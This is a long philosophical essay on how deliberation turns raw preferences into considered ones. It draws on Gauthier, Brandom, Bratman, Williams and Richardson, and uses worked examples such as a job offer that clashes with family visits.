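# Considered preferences: how deliberation revises what an agent wants

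## What is a considered preference, and why distinguish it from a raw one?

A considered preference is one that a person still endorses after examining it in light of their experience, their beliefs and the other things they want. A raw preference is one that a person has before any such examination. Someone who wakes up wanting to skip a dental appointment and stay in bed has a raw preference. They may drop it and get up once they think about the toothache to come, but if they still prefer to stay in bed, the preference has become a considered one.

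In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show why people who pursue only their own ends would have reason to accept moral constraints. He builds the book's theory of rational choice on the distinction between considered and raw preferences, which he arrived at by disagreeing with economists about what a preference is.

### Preference and utility

In economics, an agent has a preference when it ranks one outcome above another. Preferring coffee to beer therefore counts as a preference, but simply wanting coffee does not. Even "coffee over beer" is shorthand, as the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. People rank the drinks together with their circumstances, so someone who prefers coffee with cereal at seven in the morning may well prefer beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. People can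 also have preferences about outcomes that no one can choose, such as preferring that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

Economists usually ask that an agent's ranking of outcomes be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z.

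Utility is a measure of preference, and it is easy to construct under these conditions. Hausman imagines an agent, Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness means that every option has a line, and transitivity means that no option belongs on two. Utilities are any numbers assigned to the lines so that higher lines get higher numbers. They show only the order of Jill's preferences. A banana has more utility than an apple because she prefers it, not the reverse. When outcomes are uncertain, economists add further conditions on preference that make utility an interval measure, like temperature in Celsius, so that the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. Gauthier uses this kind of utility.

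Economists model an agent who has already finished deliberating. The agent has a ranking of options and chooses the highest-ranked one they believe is available. No single preference in the ranking can be irrational on its own. Hausman's Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots, and economists find no fault with this until they learn that he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy and believes that mouse droppings make people ill. Economists leave out deliberation and changes of mind to keep the theory manageable, not because they consider them irrational. They don't leave them out completely, because they also hold that what an investor prefers to buy depends on what the investor expects to follow from buying it, so preferences for a company's stock change when the company settles a lawsuit.

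### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers by looking at what they choose and nothing else. Preferences and utilities seemed to him unobservable, and he wanted to replace conditions on them with a condition on behaviour. The condition now goes by the name of the weak axiom of revealed preference: if someone picks x when they could have had y, they never pick y without also picking x from any set that contains both. (The "also" allows for repeated choices, in which a person may take now one option and now another.)

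A complete and transitive ranking follows from the axiom. Say that x ranks at least as high as y for an agent if the agent picks x from some set containing both. Now suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, that y ranks at least as high as z, and that the agent is offered all three. The agent must pick at least one. If they pick z, the axiom requires that they also pick y, and if they pick y, it requires that they also pick x. So the agent picks x in every case, and because z was also available, x ranks at least as high as z.

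On one view, a preference is just a pattern in an agent's choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes this view from two other ideas that are also called revealed preference theory: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choice data, and the thesis that economists should admit no other evidence. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour "behaviourism". They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states, as real as the electrons of physics. Behaviourism still has adherents, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in an essay quoted by Hausman that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

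The usual objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the agent believes. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged. His real options include eloping with her, so on a strict reading of the definition he prefers death to elopement, which is absurd. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must consult an agent's beliefs to say which options the agent is choosing between, but argues that preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. Beck replies that economists must also decide which of the believed features of an option to include in its description. The relevant features are those the agent cares about, so the description already relies on preferences under another name. I think Beck has the stronger argument as it stands, but Gauthier's case does not depend on it, because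 his complaint would apply even if everybody's beliefs were true.

### Gauthier's two departures

Gauthier allowed that preferences inferred from choices may serve economists well enough, but denied that they suffice for a theory of rational behaviour in general. In *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (2011), the philosopher Robert Brandom reads the relevant pages closely and finds two changes in them.

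Behaviourists hold that only choices reveal preferences. Gauthier thinks speech reveals them too, so a preference has a behavioural side, what the agent is disposed to choose, and an attitudinal side, what the agent says they prefer. He presumes that the two agree until there is clear evidence that they do not, but they are "distinct, and may be in conflict".

The other change is that only preferences that are stable under experience and reflection give an agent genuine reasons for action. Crawl Across the Ocean's *Morals By Agreement* (2009), a blog summary of the chapter, relays some of Gauthier's examples. A diner who orders a poor wine with dinner, never having tasted a better match of wine and food, lacks experience. Someone who agrees to a proposal on impulse and regrets it at once has not reflected. A third person drinks a glass of wine without knowing that it contains poison. This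 case is a little different, because nothing is wrong with preferring wine and the mistake is a false belief about what is in the glass.

A preference can be considered without being wise. Gauthier holds that a person who never thinks about tomorrow chooses irrationally, but that a person who has thought about it and does not care may rationally disregard it: "prudence is rational for those who have a considered preference for being prudent". It is not quite clear how strictly he requires preferences to be considered. Kurt Baier, in *Rationality, Value, and Preference* (1988), noticed that Gauthier makes being considered a condition of rational preference, yet allows that a choice based on an insufficiently considered preference need not be irrational. Baier concluded that either the condition is not really necessary or people can choose rationally on irrational preferences.

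Gauthier needs both changes to reconcile his view of value with the book's main thesis. He takes value to be subjective, so that an outcome is good for a person because that person prefers it, and he takes a rational agent to be one who maximises value. The thesis is that it can be rational to be a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps to a mutually beneficial agreement, provided others can be expected to keep to it too, even when breaking it would bring them more. If he had kept the behaviourist's definitions, value would be utility, and utility would be whatever the agent's choices maximise. Nobody could then be a constrained maximiser, because anyone who chose to keep the agreement would thereby show that they preferred keeping it, and so would not be limiting their pursuit of utility. As Brandom observes, Gauthier could not even state his thesis coherently on those definitions. He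 therefore separates preference from choice by letting speech count as evidence of preference, and identifies value with the measure of considered preference only.

### The smoker and the cycle

Two cases also give reasons for the changes that do not depend on the rest of Gauthier's book. In each, an agent looks plainly irrational, but a behaviourist has no way to say so.

Suppose a smoker says that they prefer health to illness, believes that smoking leads to illness, and concludes that on balance they would prefer not to smoke. Then they light a cigarette. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. If choice settles what a person prefers, as behaviourists hold, this person prefers smoking, and their remark about health was false, insincere, or about something other than preference. In each case the smoker has only one preference, which the cigarette satisfies, so there is no second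 preference for it to conflict with. Treating speech as another choice, of which words to utter, does not solve this problem. Brandom points out that smoking the cigarette conflicts with the content of the words, which concern the very outcomes the smoker is choosing between.

Once speech counts as evidence of preference, the smoker can have two conflicting preferences, one stated and one shown in action, and we can ask whether the smoker's behavior is irrational. Gauthier wants the two to agree. On Baier's reading, he does not seem to mind which one changes, so the smoker could either quit or stop caring about health. Baier saw a difficulty in any stricter rule. If it mattered which preference changed, agreement between a person's words and deeds would be poor evidence of rationality, because the person might have changed the wrong one.

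The second case is an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The money pump is the standard way to show that something is wrong with these preferences, and Baier illustrates it with fruit. Suppose I prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a peach, and a peach to an apple, and I am holding a peach. I will pay a cent to swap it for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a peach. I now have the peach I started with and three cents less.

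But the argument assumes that the agent has the three preferences, and the behaviourist cannot grant that. If preference is defined as what utility measures, and utility as what choices maximise, the agent's choices would have to fit numbers with U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). No such numbers exist, because U(A) would have to be greater than itself. The behaviourist therefore has to say that the agent has no preferences among A, B and C, and, in Brandom's words, "it is not irrational not to have preferences".

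A behaviourist might define preference pair by pair, without utility. Hausman states the central claim of revealed preference theory in roughly this form: an agent prefers x to y if they sometimes choose x when y is available and never choose y when x is. By this definition, an agent who only ever meets the options in pairs, and always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, has all three preferences. But the cycle disappears once the agent chooses from all three options together. If they take A, they have chosen it while C was available, so they no longer prefer C to A. Taking B or C removes one of the other preferences in the same way. If the definition is about what the agent *would* choose, they never had the full cycle, because whatever they would choose from the three rules out one of the preferences. An economist can still usefully report that the choices violate the weak axiom, but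 this describes a pattern in behaviour and does not identify attitudes that the agent ought not to hold together.

Hausman describes another way to remove the cycle. If an apple when the alternative is a pear counts as a different outcome from an apple when the alternative is a peach, the ranking is no longer circular. One can redescribe any intransitive preferences this way. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That may well be the right rule, but nobody can apply it by watching choices alone.

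### Preferences as premises

The cycle also shows why a preference must be something a person can state. To find the fault, the agent has to think something like "if I prefer A to B, and B to C, then I ought not to prefer C to A", and only a declarative sentence can follow the "if". A pull towards the apple can make someone reach for it but cannot be a premise. To reason about the preference, the agent needs a statement such as "I prefer the apple to the pear", which they can combine with other premises to see what follows. Even when a preference already shows in behaviour, as the smoker's does, the person has to put it into words before they can examine it.

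Strictly, this argument establishes less than Gauthier wants. It requires that preferences *can* be put into words, but it does not establish that some preferences show *only* in words. For that, Gauthier has to rely on the example of the smoker, who says that they prefer health but chooses cigarettes. Brandom asks what makes the smoker's remark express a preference and not, say, admiration for healthy people. He thinks that Gauthier never answers this. His own answer is that the speaker undertakes a commitment to choose in a certain way, much as someone does in making a promise, and that people can commit themselves to choices they are not disposed to make. The smoker's commitment then conflicts with their disposition. This is a plausible account of the smoker, but it relies on a notion of what one is bound to do, and Gauthier had hoped to explain reasons for action without starting from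 any such notion.

Gauthier requires a considered preference to be "stable under experience and reflection," but the phrase doesn't specify how an agent tests for this. In Brandom's view, the agent mainly works out the consequences of the preferred outcome and judges them by its other preferences. This may not be reasoning in the strict sense, since a belief can be true or false and it is not obvious that a preference can. If it is reasoning, it is unclear whether anyone could write down its steps exactly enough for a computer to carry them out. Another question is how much authority a preference gains by passing this test. For Gauthier, considered preferences alone determine what a person has reason to do, even when the person has reflected on the future and decided to ignore it.

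## How does deliberation test a preference against beliefs and other preferences?

A firm 400 km away has offered Ruth a job, and she prefers it to her current one. She also prefers seeing her parents every week, as she does now, to seeing them once a month. Neither preference looks odd by itself, and Ruth could hold both for weeks without noticing that they are connected. She would discover the connection through consideration, the process that turns raw preferences into considered ones.

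Brandom describes this process in one paragraph of his essay on Gauthier, first published in 2001 in Morris and Ripstein's *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a volume of essays for Gauthier. The paragraph can be divided into five steps, though he does not number them.

### From a stated preference to an endorsed one

1. Ruth states the preference she wants to examine: she prefers the new job to her present one.
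2. She adds her collateral beliefs, the background beliefs that will serve as extra premises. She believes that taking the job means living 400 km from her parents. She also believes that she could not keep up an 800 km round trip every weekend and would manage it about once a month.
3. She infers what the preferred outcome would bring with it. If she takes the job she will live far away, and if she lives far away she will see her parents monthly.
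4. She judges those consequences by her other preferences. Since she prefers weekly visits to monthly ones, the monthly visits count against the job.
5. She endorses the preference for the job, or she relinquishes it.

The belief about the weekend drive is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because distance alone doesn't stop anyone from visiting every week. Much of deliberation is probably noticing premises like this one, which people rely on without having stated them.

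In step 3, Brandom has the agent consider the consequences of acting on the preference as well as those of satisfying it. So Ruth should also think about what taking the job would involve before she arrives, such as giving notice in the middle of a project that her colleagues depend on. Consequences can also count in favour of a preference. If she has always wanted to live by the sea and the firm is on the coast, step 4 gives her more reason to want the job.

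The preferences used as standards in step 4 may themselves be raw. Ruth may never have asked whether weekly visits are worth wanting, and when she does, she may realise that her parents would like some weekends to themselves. Brandom allows both raw and already considered preferences to serve as standards. He has to allow raw ones, because nobody could begin if every standard had to pass the test first. As a result, a considered preference remains open to challenge. If Ruth turns down the job for the sake of the weekly visits and later stops caring about them, she has lost her reason for turning it down.

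### What a stated preference commits Ruth to

The monthly visits can count against the job only if Ruth has to answer for them when she says that she prefers the job. Brandom's view that a stated preference is a commitment is meant to explain why she does. What she undertakes, more exactly, is a commitment to a pattern of practical reasoning, that is, reasoning that ends in doing something. For someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B, the pattern is this:

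Suppose X is necessary and sufficient for A, Y is necessary and sufficient for B, and an agent cannot do both X and Y. If the agent has no competing commitments, it should do X.

In Ruth's case, A is having the new job and B is keeping the old one. X might be signing the firm's contract, and Y turning it down. Ruth cannot do both, so her stated preference commits her to signing, unless another of her commitments conflicts with signing. Brandom calls this a pattern because X and Y can be any actions. If it turned out that she had to pass an exam to get the job, the same preference would commit her to taking the exam.

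The pattern of inference has beliefs as premises and an action as its conclusion. If I believe that it is raining and that only an umbrella will keep me dry, I have a reason to open one only if I also prefer to stay dry. For Brandom, stating that preference amounts to accepting the step from those beliefs to opening the umbrella, but only for myself. When Ruth says that she prefers the new job, she commits nobody else to wanting it, and a friend who reports her preference is not committed to wanting it either. This is how Brandom accounts for the subjectivity of preference.

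He states the pattern for cases in which the agent knows what each action will produce, but most actions are less certain. If the firm had only invited Ruth to apply, applying would be necessary for getting the job but not sufficient, so the pattern would not cover her case. One could repair it by adding probabilities, as economists do, but then it matters how much more she prefers the new job, which her statement doesn't specify.

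### Commitment without entitlement

Commitments to outcomes stand in the same logical relations as the outcomes themselves. If A entails C, committing to choose A also commits the agent to choosing C. If A is incompatible with B, commitment to A is incompatible with commitment to B. In an actual deliberation, these relations hold given the agent's background beliefs. For Ruth, this job entails monthly visits to her parents only because of what she believes about distances and weekends.

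Brandom explains how people can have incompatible commitments by separating commitment from entitlement. People undertake a commitment simply by saying or doing something that counts as undertaking it, but they need some justification to be entitled to it. In a companion paper, *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* (1998), he credits Kant with the idea that our entitlement to a commitment is always open to question, and that we vindicate it by giving reasons.

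In his example, he promises to drive you to the airport at ten tomorrow morning and to take his son to rowing practice at the same time, on a river a long way from the airport. Both promises are real commitments, but he cannot be entitled to both, and he will let somebody down. He accordingly defines two claims as incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other.

The test also needs a rule that Brandom gives in a footnote. If commitment to p brings commitment to q with it, then nobody can be entitled to p without being entitled to q. Suppose for now that Ruth is committed outright both to taking the job (J) and to visiting every week (W). Given her beliefs, J entails not-W, so in committing to J she also commits to not-W. But her commitment to W precludes entitlement to not-W, so by the rule she is not entitled to J. Without the rule, she would see that J has an unwelcome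 consequence but would have no reason to think any worse of her preference for J.

The argument also works in reverse. Given the same beliefs, W entails not-J, so by committing to weekly visits Ruth also commits to not taking the job. Because she is committed to taking the job, she is not entitled to that commitment. She is therefore not entitled to W either.

Ruth can resolve the incompatibility by dropping her preference for the new job, dropping her preference for weekly visits, or revising one of the beliefs that connect them. Perhaps the firm would let her work from her parents' house on Mondays, or there is a fast train she has not heard about. The incompatibility itself does not favour any of these options, so any rule for choosing what to give up has to come from somewhere else. Someone who tells Ruth that she has to turn the job down because it clashes with seeing her parents is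 also assuming that the visits matter more, and she could reject that assumption.

However, Ruth can't revise her beliefs just because she wants something. She can give up weekly visits because she wants the job more, but she needs evidence about the drive to stop believing that it is unmanageable. If logic were her only guide, she could infer from J and W together that she can manage both, and so that the drive must be manageable after all, but that would be wishful thinking. Deliberation can give Ruth a motive to look for a train, but she has to check a timetable to find out whether there is one.

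Brandom holds that until the conflict is resolved, the agent "cannot be said to be acting for reasons ...". This seems too strong. If Ruth signs the contract tomorrow because the work is more interesting, she has acted for a reason, though maybe not a sufficient one, since she has not weighed it against the visits. His account needs only the weaker claim that neither preference justifies her choice while it conflicts with the other. He also considers the objection that some conflicts are not worth the trouble of resolving, so it would be rational to leave them alone. He replies that such an agent can treat their current view as good enough for practical purposes without having worked out what they ultimately have reason to do, though he grants that this reply would take a good deal of work to defend.

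### Preferences that would not last

A preference can also fail when no other preference conflicts with it, because the person who has it does not expect to keep it. Brandom imagines someone who prefers electing the city council by districts to electing it at large, but says they would probably change their mind if they looked into it. In his view, this person has reported which answer they are inclined to give and warned others not to rely on it, but has not endorsed a preference.

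Brandom compares this to a remark about a belief. Someone supposes that neither "problem" nor "solution" occurs in the King James Bible, but thinks they would probably change their mind if they checked. The supposition is in fact true. The trouble with the remark is that the speaker is unwilling to use the supposition as a premise and accept what follows from it, and Brandom takes willingness to do so to be part of believing something. He thinks endorsing a preference involves a similar willingness to act on what follows from it.

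Considered preferences need not be permanent. People may change their minds about what they prefer, as they may about what they believe, and in this respect a preference differs from a promise. Ruth can endorse her preference for the new job while admitting that she might be wrong about it. If she expects that one conversation with the firm's employees would put her off, she should have it first.

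Brandom's wording is a little too broad here. He describes the unstable preferences as transitory or short-lived, likely to give way to contrary ones, "paradigmatically upon the receipt of further information". But many short-lived preferences are reasonable. A thirsty person has good reason to prefer a glass of water to a sandwich, even though they know the preference will change once they have drunk the water. The problem in the council example is that the speaker expects to abandon the preference on learning more, and so already suspects that it depends on ignorance. If the condition covers only preferences of this kind, instability fits into the five steps, because the beliefs that Ruth adds in step 2 include beliefs about what she would prefer if she knew more.

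### Wanting the dentist without wanting the pain

An obvious objection to step 3 is that wanting an outcome does not generally mean wanting what comes with it. People who want to see the dentist, and know it will hurt, do not want the pain. So Ruth's preference for the job does not give her a preference for monthly visits, and it is unclear what her preference for weekly visits clashes with.

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Michael Bratman compares what two bomber pilots intend. Terror Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will destroy the school next door. He has worried a great deal about the children and concluded that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while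 Strategic Bomber expects them but, it seems, does not intend them.

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to formalize an agent's beliefs and goals. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque wanted an agent that could intend something without intending all its foreseen side effects. As Meyer, Broersen and Herzig reconstruct their system in *BDI Logics* (2015), an agent's beliefs leave open a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might turn out, and the agent chooses among them. Whatever the agent believes is true in every world it can choose. If it believes that a visit to the dentist brings pain, then every world it can choose that contains the visit also contains the pain, so an agent that chooses the visit also chooses the pain, in this thin sense of choosing.

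Cohen and Levesque keep the pain out of the agent's intentions by requiring more of an intention. In a simplified form, an agent intends something if it meets these conditions:

- It chooses that the thing will eventually be true and believes that it is not true yet.
- It will keep this goal until it believes that it has achieved the thing or that the thing is out of reach.
- It believes that it will bring the thing about by an action of its own.

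A patient who learns on the way to the dentist that a better anaesthetic is available will stop choosing worlds with pain, although they have not yet felt any pain and do not think it impossible. The pain therefore fails the condition that an agent keeps a goal until it is achieved or believed impossible, so the patient never intended it.

This explanation depends on the patient's beliefs changing at some point, which is an odd basis for distinguishing intending from foreseeing. A patient who is sure about the pain throughout does not want it any more than other patients do. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* compares Cohen and Levesque's logic with a rival and concludes that theirs does not solve all the side-effect problems. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) adds two reasons, unrelated to disliking the consequences, why intending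 something does not mean intending all its consequences: people do not work out everything that follows from what they intend, and they do not intend what they believe to be beyond their control.

Meyer and colleagues describe a logic in which even the thin sort of choosing does not extend to side effects. In this logic, an agent who prefers φ and ψ together no longer has to prefer φ. Brandom could not accept this, because if Ruth could prefer "the job and a flat by the sea" without this committing her to the job, she could not examine a preference by drawing out its consequences, as step 3 requires.

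### Is it enough that Ruth is committed to the side effects?

Brandom's account already contains a reply. Choosing or committing oneself to A means also choosing or committing oneself to whatever A entails, "will-one, nill-one" (whether one likes it or not). A tenant who signs a lease is bound by its pet clause, even if they hate it or have not read it. Similarly, Ruth's preference for the job makes her answerable for the monthly visits, whether or not she wants them.

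The reply also covers consequences that people have not worked out. An agent does not intend what has never occurred to them, but they can be committed to it, which is why they can discover something by deliberating. But if the firm is secretly planning to move abroad next year, Ruth cannot take this into account when she deliberates. The commitments that matter for consideration are those that follow from what she believes, whether or not she has noticed them yet.

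Bratman's bomber cases are only weak evidence against this. Strategic Bomber thought hard about the children, and Bratman believes he had to. In a passage quoted in Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2023), Bratman writes that "clear-headedness and intellectual honesty" require an agent who has seriously considered a side effect to choose the whole scenario, including the side effect. The agent leaves the side effect out only afterwards, when forming an intention.

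The philosopher Gilbert Harman disagreed even with this. He thought a decision should include only an end and the means to it, because an agent can keep track of side effects through beliefs, and deciding on them as well would waste mental effort. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, answers him with a case close to Ruth's. A father cannot both go to a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but he is so uncomfortable with the choice that he never decides to leave the child at school and merely predicts that he will. Rozeboom argues that the father has not really settled what to do. An agent who discovers a serious drawback after making a decision may well become unsettled again. This would be hard to understand if believing in the drawback were enough to come to terms with it, since the agent believes in it as soon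 as they discover it. The father lacks a willingness to accept the drawback, which he could have while still disliking it.

This seems right for drawbacks that helped make the choice difficult, which are the ones Ruth faces. If she endorses her preference for the job in step 5, she has to accept that she will see less of her parents, though she does not have to be pleased about it. So the side-effect objection does not show that she may ignore the monthly visits, and Brandom's reply succeeds to that extent.

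It is hard to say exactly what Ruth is committed to. Peet takes from Bratman three marks of an intention: it requires the agent to work out how to carry it out, rules out options that would defeat it, and usually leads the agent to try. Ruth's commitment to monthly visits has none of them. She does not have to work out how to keep her visits down to one a month, she is free to take a new train that would let her come every week, and she is not trying to stay away.

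The commitment does not fit Brandom's pattern for a preference, either. Suppose the firm opens a branch in her parents' town and offers her the same job there. If preferring the job had committed her to preferring monthly visits to weekly ones, that commitment would now count in favour of the distant branch, but she has no such commitment.

Peet proposes that a commitment of this kind always involves a contrast. In his example, a billionaire offers Ben three million dollars to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers that there is a family inside, and keeps going because he will lose the money if he stops. It sounds wrong to say that Ben intends to kill the family, but right to say that he intends to kill them *rather than stop pumping*. He does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, and he would not try to stop them from leaving the house. Peet takes this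 structure from preference, since people always prefer one thing to another.

This gives a sensible result for Ruth. If she endorses the job, she is committed to monthly visits rather than turning the job down, but not to monthly visits rather than weekly ones. But a commitment of this form no longer contradicts her preference for weekly visits over monthly ones. She can hold both because they compare different options.

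One can see this by listing the four combinations in an order that Ruth might rank them in, best first:

1. the new job with weekly visits
2. the new job with monthly visits
3. her present job with weekly visits
4. her present job with monthly visits

The ranking is complete and transitive. She prefers the new job if the visits stay the same, and weekly visits if the job stays the same. Both preferences would hold even if the two middle options swapped places. Her beliefs about the distance rule out her top option but leave the ranking unchanged. A faster train could make that option possible, but no fact of that kind would resolve the cycle of apple, pear and peach.

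The earlier argument that Ruth is entitled neither to the job nor to the visits depends on the assumption that she is committed to each outright, regardless of the other. People do sometimes talk about what they want this way. But Brandom's pattern for a preference includes the words "in the absence of competing commitments", so neither of Ruth's preferences binds her where the other competes with it. She can turn the job down and still prefer it, other things being equal, and she would apply if the branch opened in her parents' town.

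"Relinquish" is therefore often the wrong word for what happens in step 5. Ruth needs a preference between the two middle lines, the new job with monthly visits and her present job with weekly ones. Neither of her original preferences contains it, and drawing out their consequences will show her that she needs it but won't supply it.

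## Which considerations may revise a preference?

Ruth still has to choose between the new job with monthly visits and her present job with weekly ones. So far she has drawn only on her beliefs and her other preferences. Suppose she has also promised her colleagues that she will stay on their project until the autumn, and that she doesn't much care whether she keeps it. Philosophers disagree about whether the promise may count against the new job.

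Gauthier's principles imply that a consideration may not revise a preference if it bears on none of the agent's existing preferences. He belongs to a tradition going back to David Hume, in which every reason for action starts from the agent's preferences. In this tradition, reasoning can show agents how to get what they prefer and whether their preferences are consistent, but a fact that bears on none of their preferences gives them no reason to act. Brandom compares this view with the empiricist doctrine that every reason for belief comes from the senses.

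He contrasts it with a view he calls "minimal kantianism". On this view, an obligation that people acknowledge can give them a reason to act even if they have no inclination to fulfil it. The view is minimal because it leaves out most of Immanuel Kant's ethics. It doesn't need a supreme moral law, and it accepts that inclinations can provide some reasons, though not all of them.

### The bank employee's necktie

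Brandom argues that Gauthier's account of consideration fits the Kantian view better than the Humean one. Consideration can start from anything an agent can state and draw consequences from, including promises, duties of office, laws and moral prohibitions as well as preferences. Ruth's promise entails staying until the autumn, so she can't both keep it and start the new job in June. None of the five steps requires her to ignore the promise.

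In Brandom's example, a bank employee going to work puts on a necktie because bank employees must wear one there. A minimal Kantian accepts this reasoning as it stands. A Humean replies that it needs another premise, that the employee prefers to meet the obligations of the job, or at least to keep it, since the bank might dismiss someone who came without a tie. Without that preference, the employee could accept the whole argument and still see no reason to wear a tie.

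A Humean could defend this by treating every obligation as a preference. Brandom objects that the two work differently in reasoning. A preference gives a reason only to the person who has it, as in the umbrella example. The dress code, if it gives reasons at all, gives them to everyone who works at the bank, and the prohibition on torturing strangers for amusement gives them to everybody. Counting all of these as preferences makes the word too broad to mean anything in particular.

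The Humean could instead keep obligations and preferences apart and insist on the extra premise. Brandom then asks what "preference" means in that premise. If it means whatever one has to add to beliefs to get a reason for action, every reason includes a preference by definition, and the Humean has discovered nothing about reasons. To make a substantive claim, the Humean needs an account of preference that doesn't already use the idea of a reason. Economists have one, because they define preferences by choices, but Gauthier gave it up when he allowed that people express some preferences only in speech.

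A preference can outweigh an obligation even if the obligation never depended on a favourable preference. If an employee wants to be fired, that preference might well outweigh the dress code, which can make the dress code seem to have depended on the employee's preferences all along. Similarly, a second witness may discredit the first, even though the first witness's testimony didn't need the second's agreement to count as evidence.

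Humeans usually also require that a reason be able to move the person who has it. Brandom replies that Gauthier has already dropped this requirement. On Gauthier's account, the smoker who says they prefer health has a reason to quit, even though they are disposed to go on smoking. This reply works against Gauthier, but other Humeans could say that the smoker does feel some pull towards health, though it is too weak to make them quit.

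Murray (1995), who sides with Gauthier in the dispute, makes a similar diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Occurrent Contractarianism*, he objects that what counts as "considered" depends on standards that are independent of a person's preferences and that nobody need find motivating. He would base morality on "occurrent" interests, which last longer than whims but whose direction and weight the person alone decides. He is at least partly right, because when Ruth tests her preferences against one another, the demand that they be compatible is not itself one of her preferences. However, Murray also needs some standard for telling an interest from a whim.

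### What a person can reach from existing motivations

Even if every reason starts from a preference, deliberation might do more than find means. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". The difficult cases are final ends, the things people want for their own sake. Ruth may have two such ends, living by the sea and seeing her parents. She can check the consequences and find that these conflict, but this doesn't settle whether she should go on wanting them, and it doesn't give her anything new to want.

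Bernard Williams accepts the Humean starting point but thinks deliberation from it can change people's preferences in many ways. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that people have a reason to do something only if it would serve some element of their "subjective motivational set". This set includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires. Desires that rest on false beliefs don't give reasons, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic.

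People can deliberate from this set in ways other than looking for means. They can find an order in which to satisfy two desires, or decide which matters more. They can also work out what would satisfy a desire. If someone who wants an entertaining evening settles on a concert, the concert is what the evening will consist of, rather than a means to it.

Williams also includes imagination. People may want something only because they haven't pictured what it would be like, and lose the desire when they do. Ruth already knows that she has no friends in the new town. If she pictures an ordinary Sunday evening there, the job may lose some of its appeal, although she has learned nothing new. If she checked only the job's consequences, she might note that she has no friends there, find no preference that this conflicts with, and move on.

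Deliberation of this kind is limited by the motivations an agent starts with. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave comes from a line of soldiers and hates everything about military life, but his family insist that he has a reason to join the army. Williams thinks their claim is false or confused if nothing in Owen's motivations could lead him to join. A moving speech might make Owen believe his family and so give him a motivation he now lacks, but to prove that he had a reason all along, they need him to acquire that motivation by deliberating correctly. He can do this only if his present motivations could lead him there, in which case he already had a reason in Williams's sense. A Kantian will say that this assumes the point at issue, that correct deliberation has to start from a motivation.

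But Williams's broad notion of motivation narrows the necktie dispute. He grants that someone who believes family honour is a reason to join the army already has a disposition to act on it. By the same argument, an employee who accepts the dress code as a reason already has the motivation the Humean requires. Brandom says that only commitments the agent acknowledges matter to their deliberation. So if Ruth accepts that her promise is a reason to stay, both views let her count it against the new job. They differ over why it counts, and over whether it can still give her a reason if she admits she made it but remains indifferent to it after reflection. Brandom thinks an acknowledged commitment can. Williams would deny this, though he could still call her inconsiderate.

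### Making a vague end specific

Henry Richardson also accepts that reasons depend in some way on the agent's motivations, but argues that people can still revise their ends rationally by specifying them. *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), distinguishes specifying an end from applying a rule and from choosing a means. People can't just deduce what to do from their ends, because the ends they start with are not strict rules covering every action. For example, someone who wants to stay close to their family has not resolved to avoid everything that reduces contact.

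In a review of the book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver gives the example of a person who begins by wanting national security, which could come about without their involvement. Through reflection, they come to want to act courageously for its own sake. They have narrowed the original end to something they can achieve themselves.

Ruth could do something similar. She wants to be close to her parents and has assumed that this means visiting every week. On reflection, she might decide that it means phoning often, spending August together and being there when one of them is ill. She would then have changed her view of what closeness is, not just found an easier way to achieve it. Monthly visits would count much less against the job, even though her beliefs about the distance hadn't changed. By checking consequences, she learned only that the job conflicts with weekly visits. Specifying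 the end lets her reconsider why she wanted those visits.

Schmidtz doubts that this is deliberation about final ends. He points out that a person can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise. This seems right about Williams's example of the entertaining evening, where nobody asks whether to be entertained. It is only partly right about Ruth. She has changed what she will regard as letting her parents down, but she hasn't asked whether to be close to them at all.

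Ruth also risks specifying the end to suit herself. If she decided that closeness requires only a Christmas card, she could take the job with a clear conscience. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, recommends choosing the specification that fits best with all her ends, which she notices partly through a trained eye for the situation. Fit alone might favour the Christmas card, because an undemanding end fits with almost anything. A better safeguard may come from the book's remark, quoted by Garver, that people's firmest practical judgements are often quite concrete. Ruth may be surer that she must be there for her father's operation than of any general principle about families. If so, she can reject any account of closeness that would let her miss it.

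### Ends that consist in acquiring other ends

Some people have too few ends to specify. Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what she wants to do with her life. He calls choosing a career a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve it by coming to have other ends. When Kate settles on becoming a surgeon, she has chosen a career and no longer needs to pursue that end. She can now pursue surgery for its own sake.

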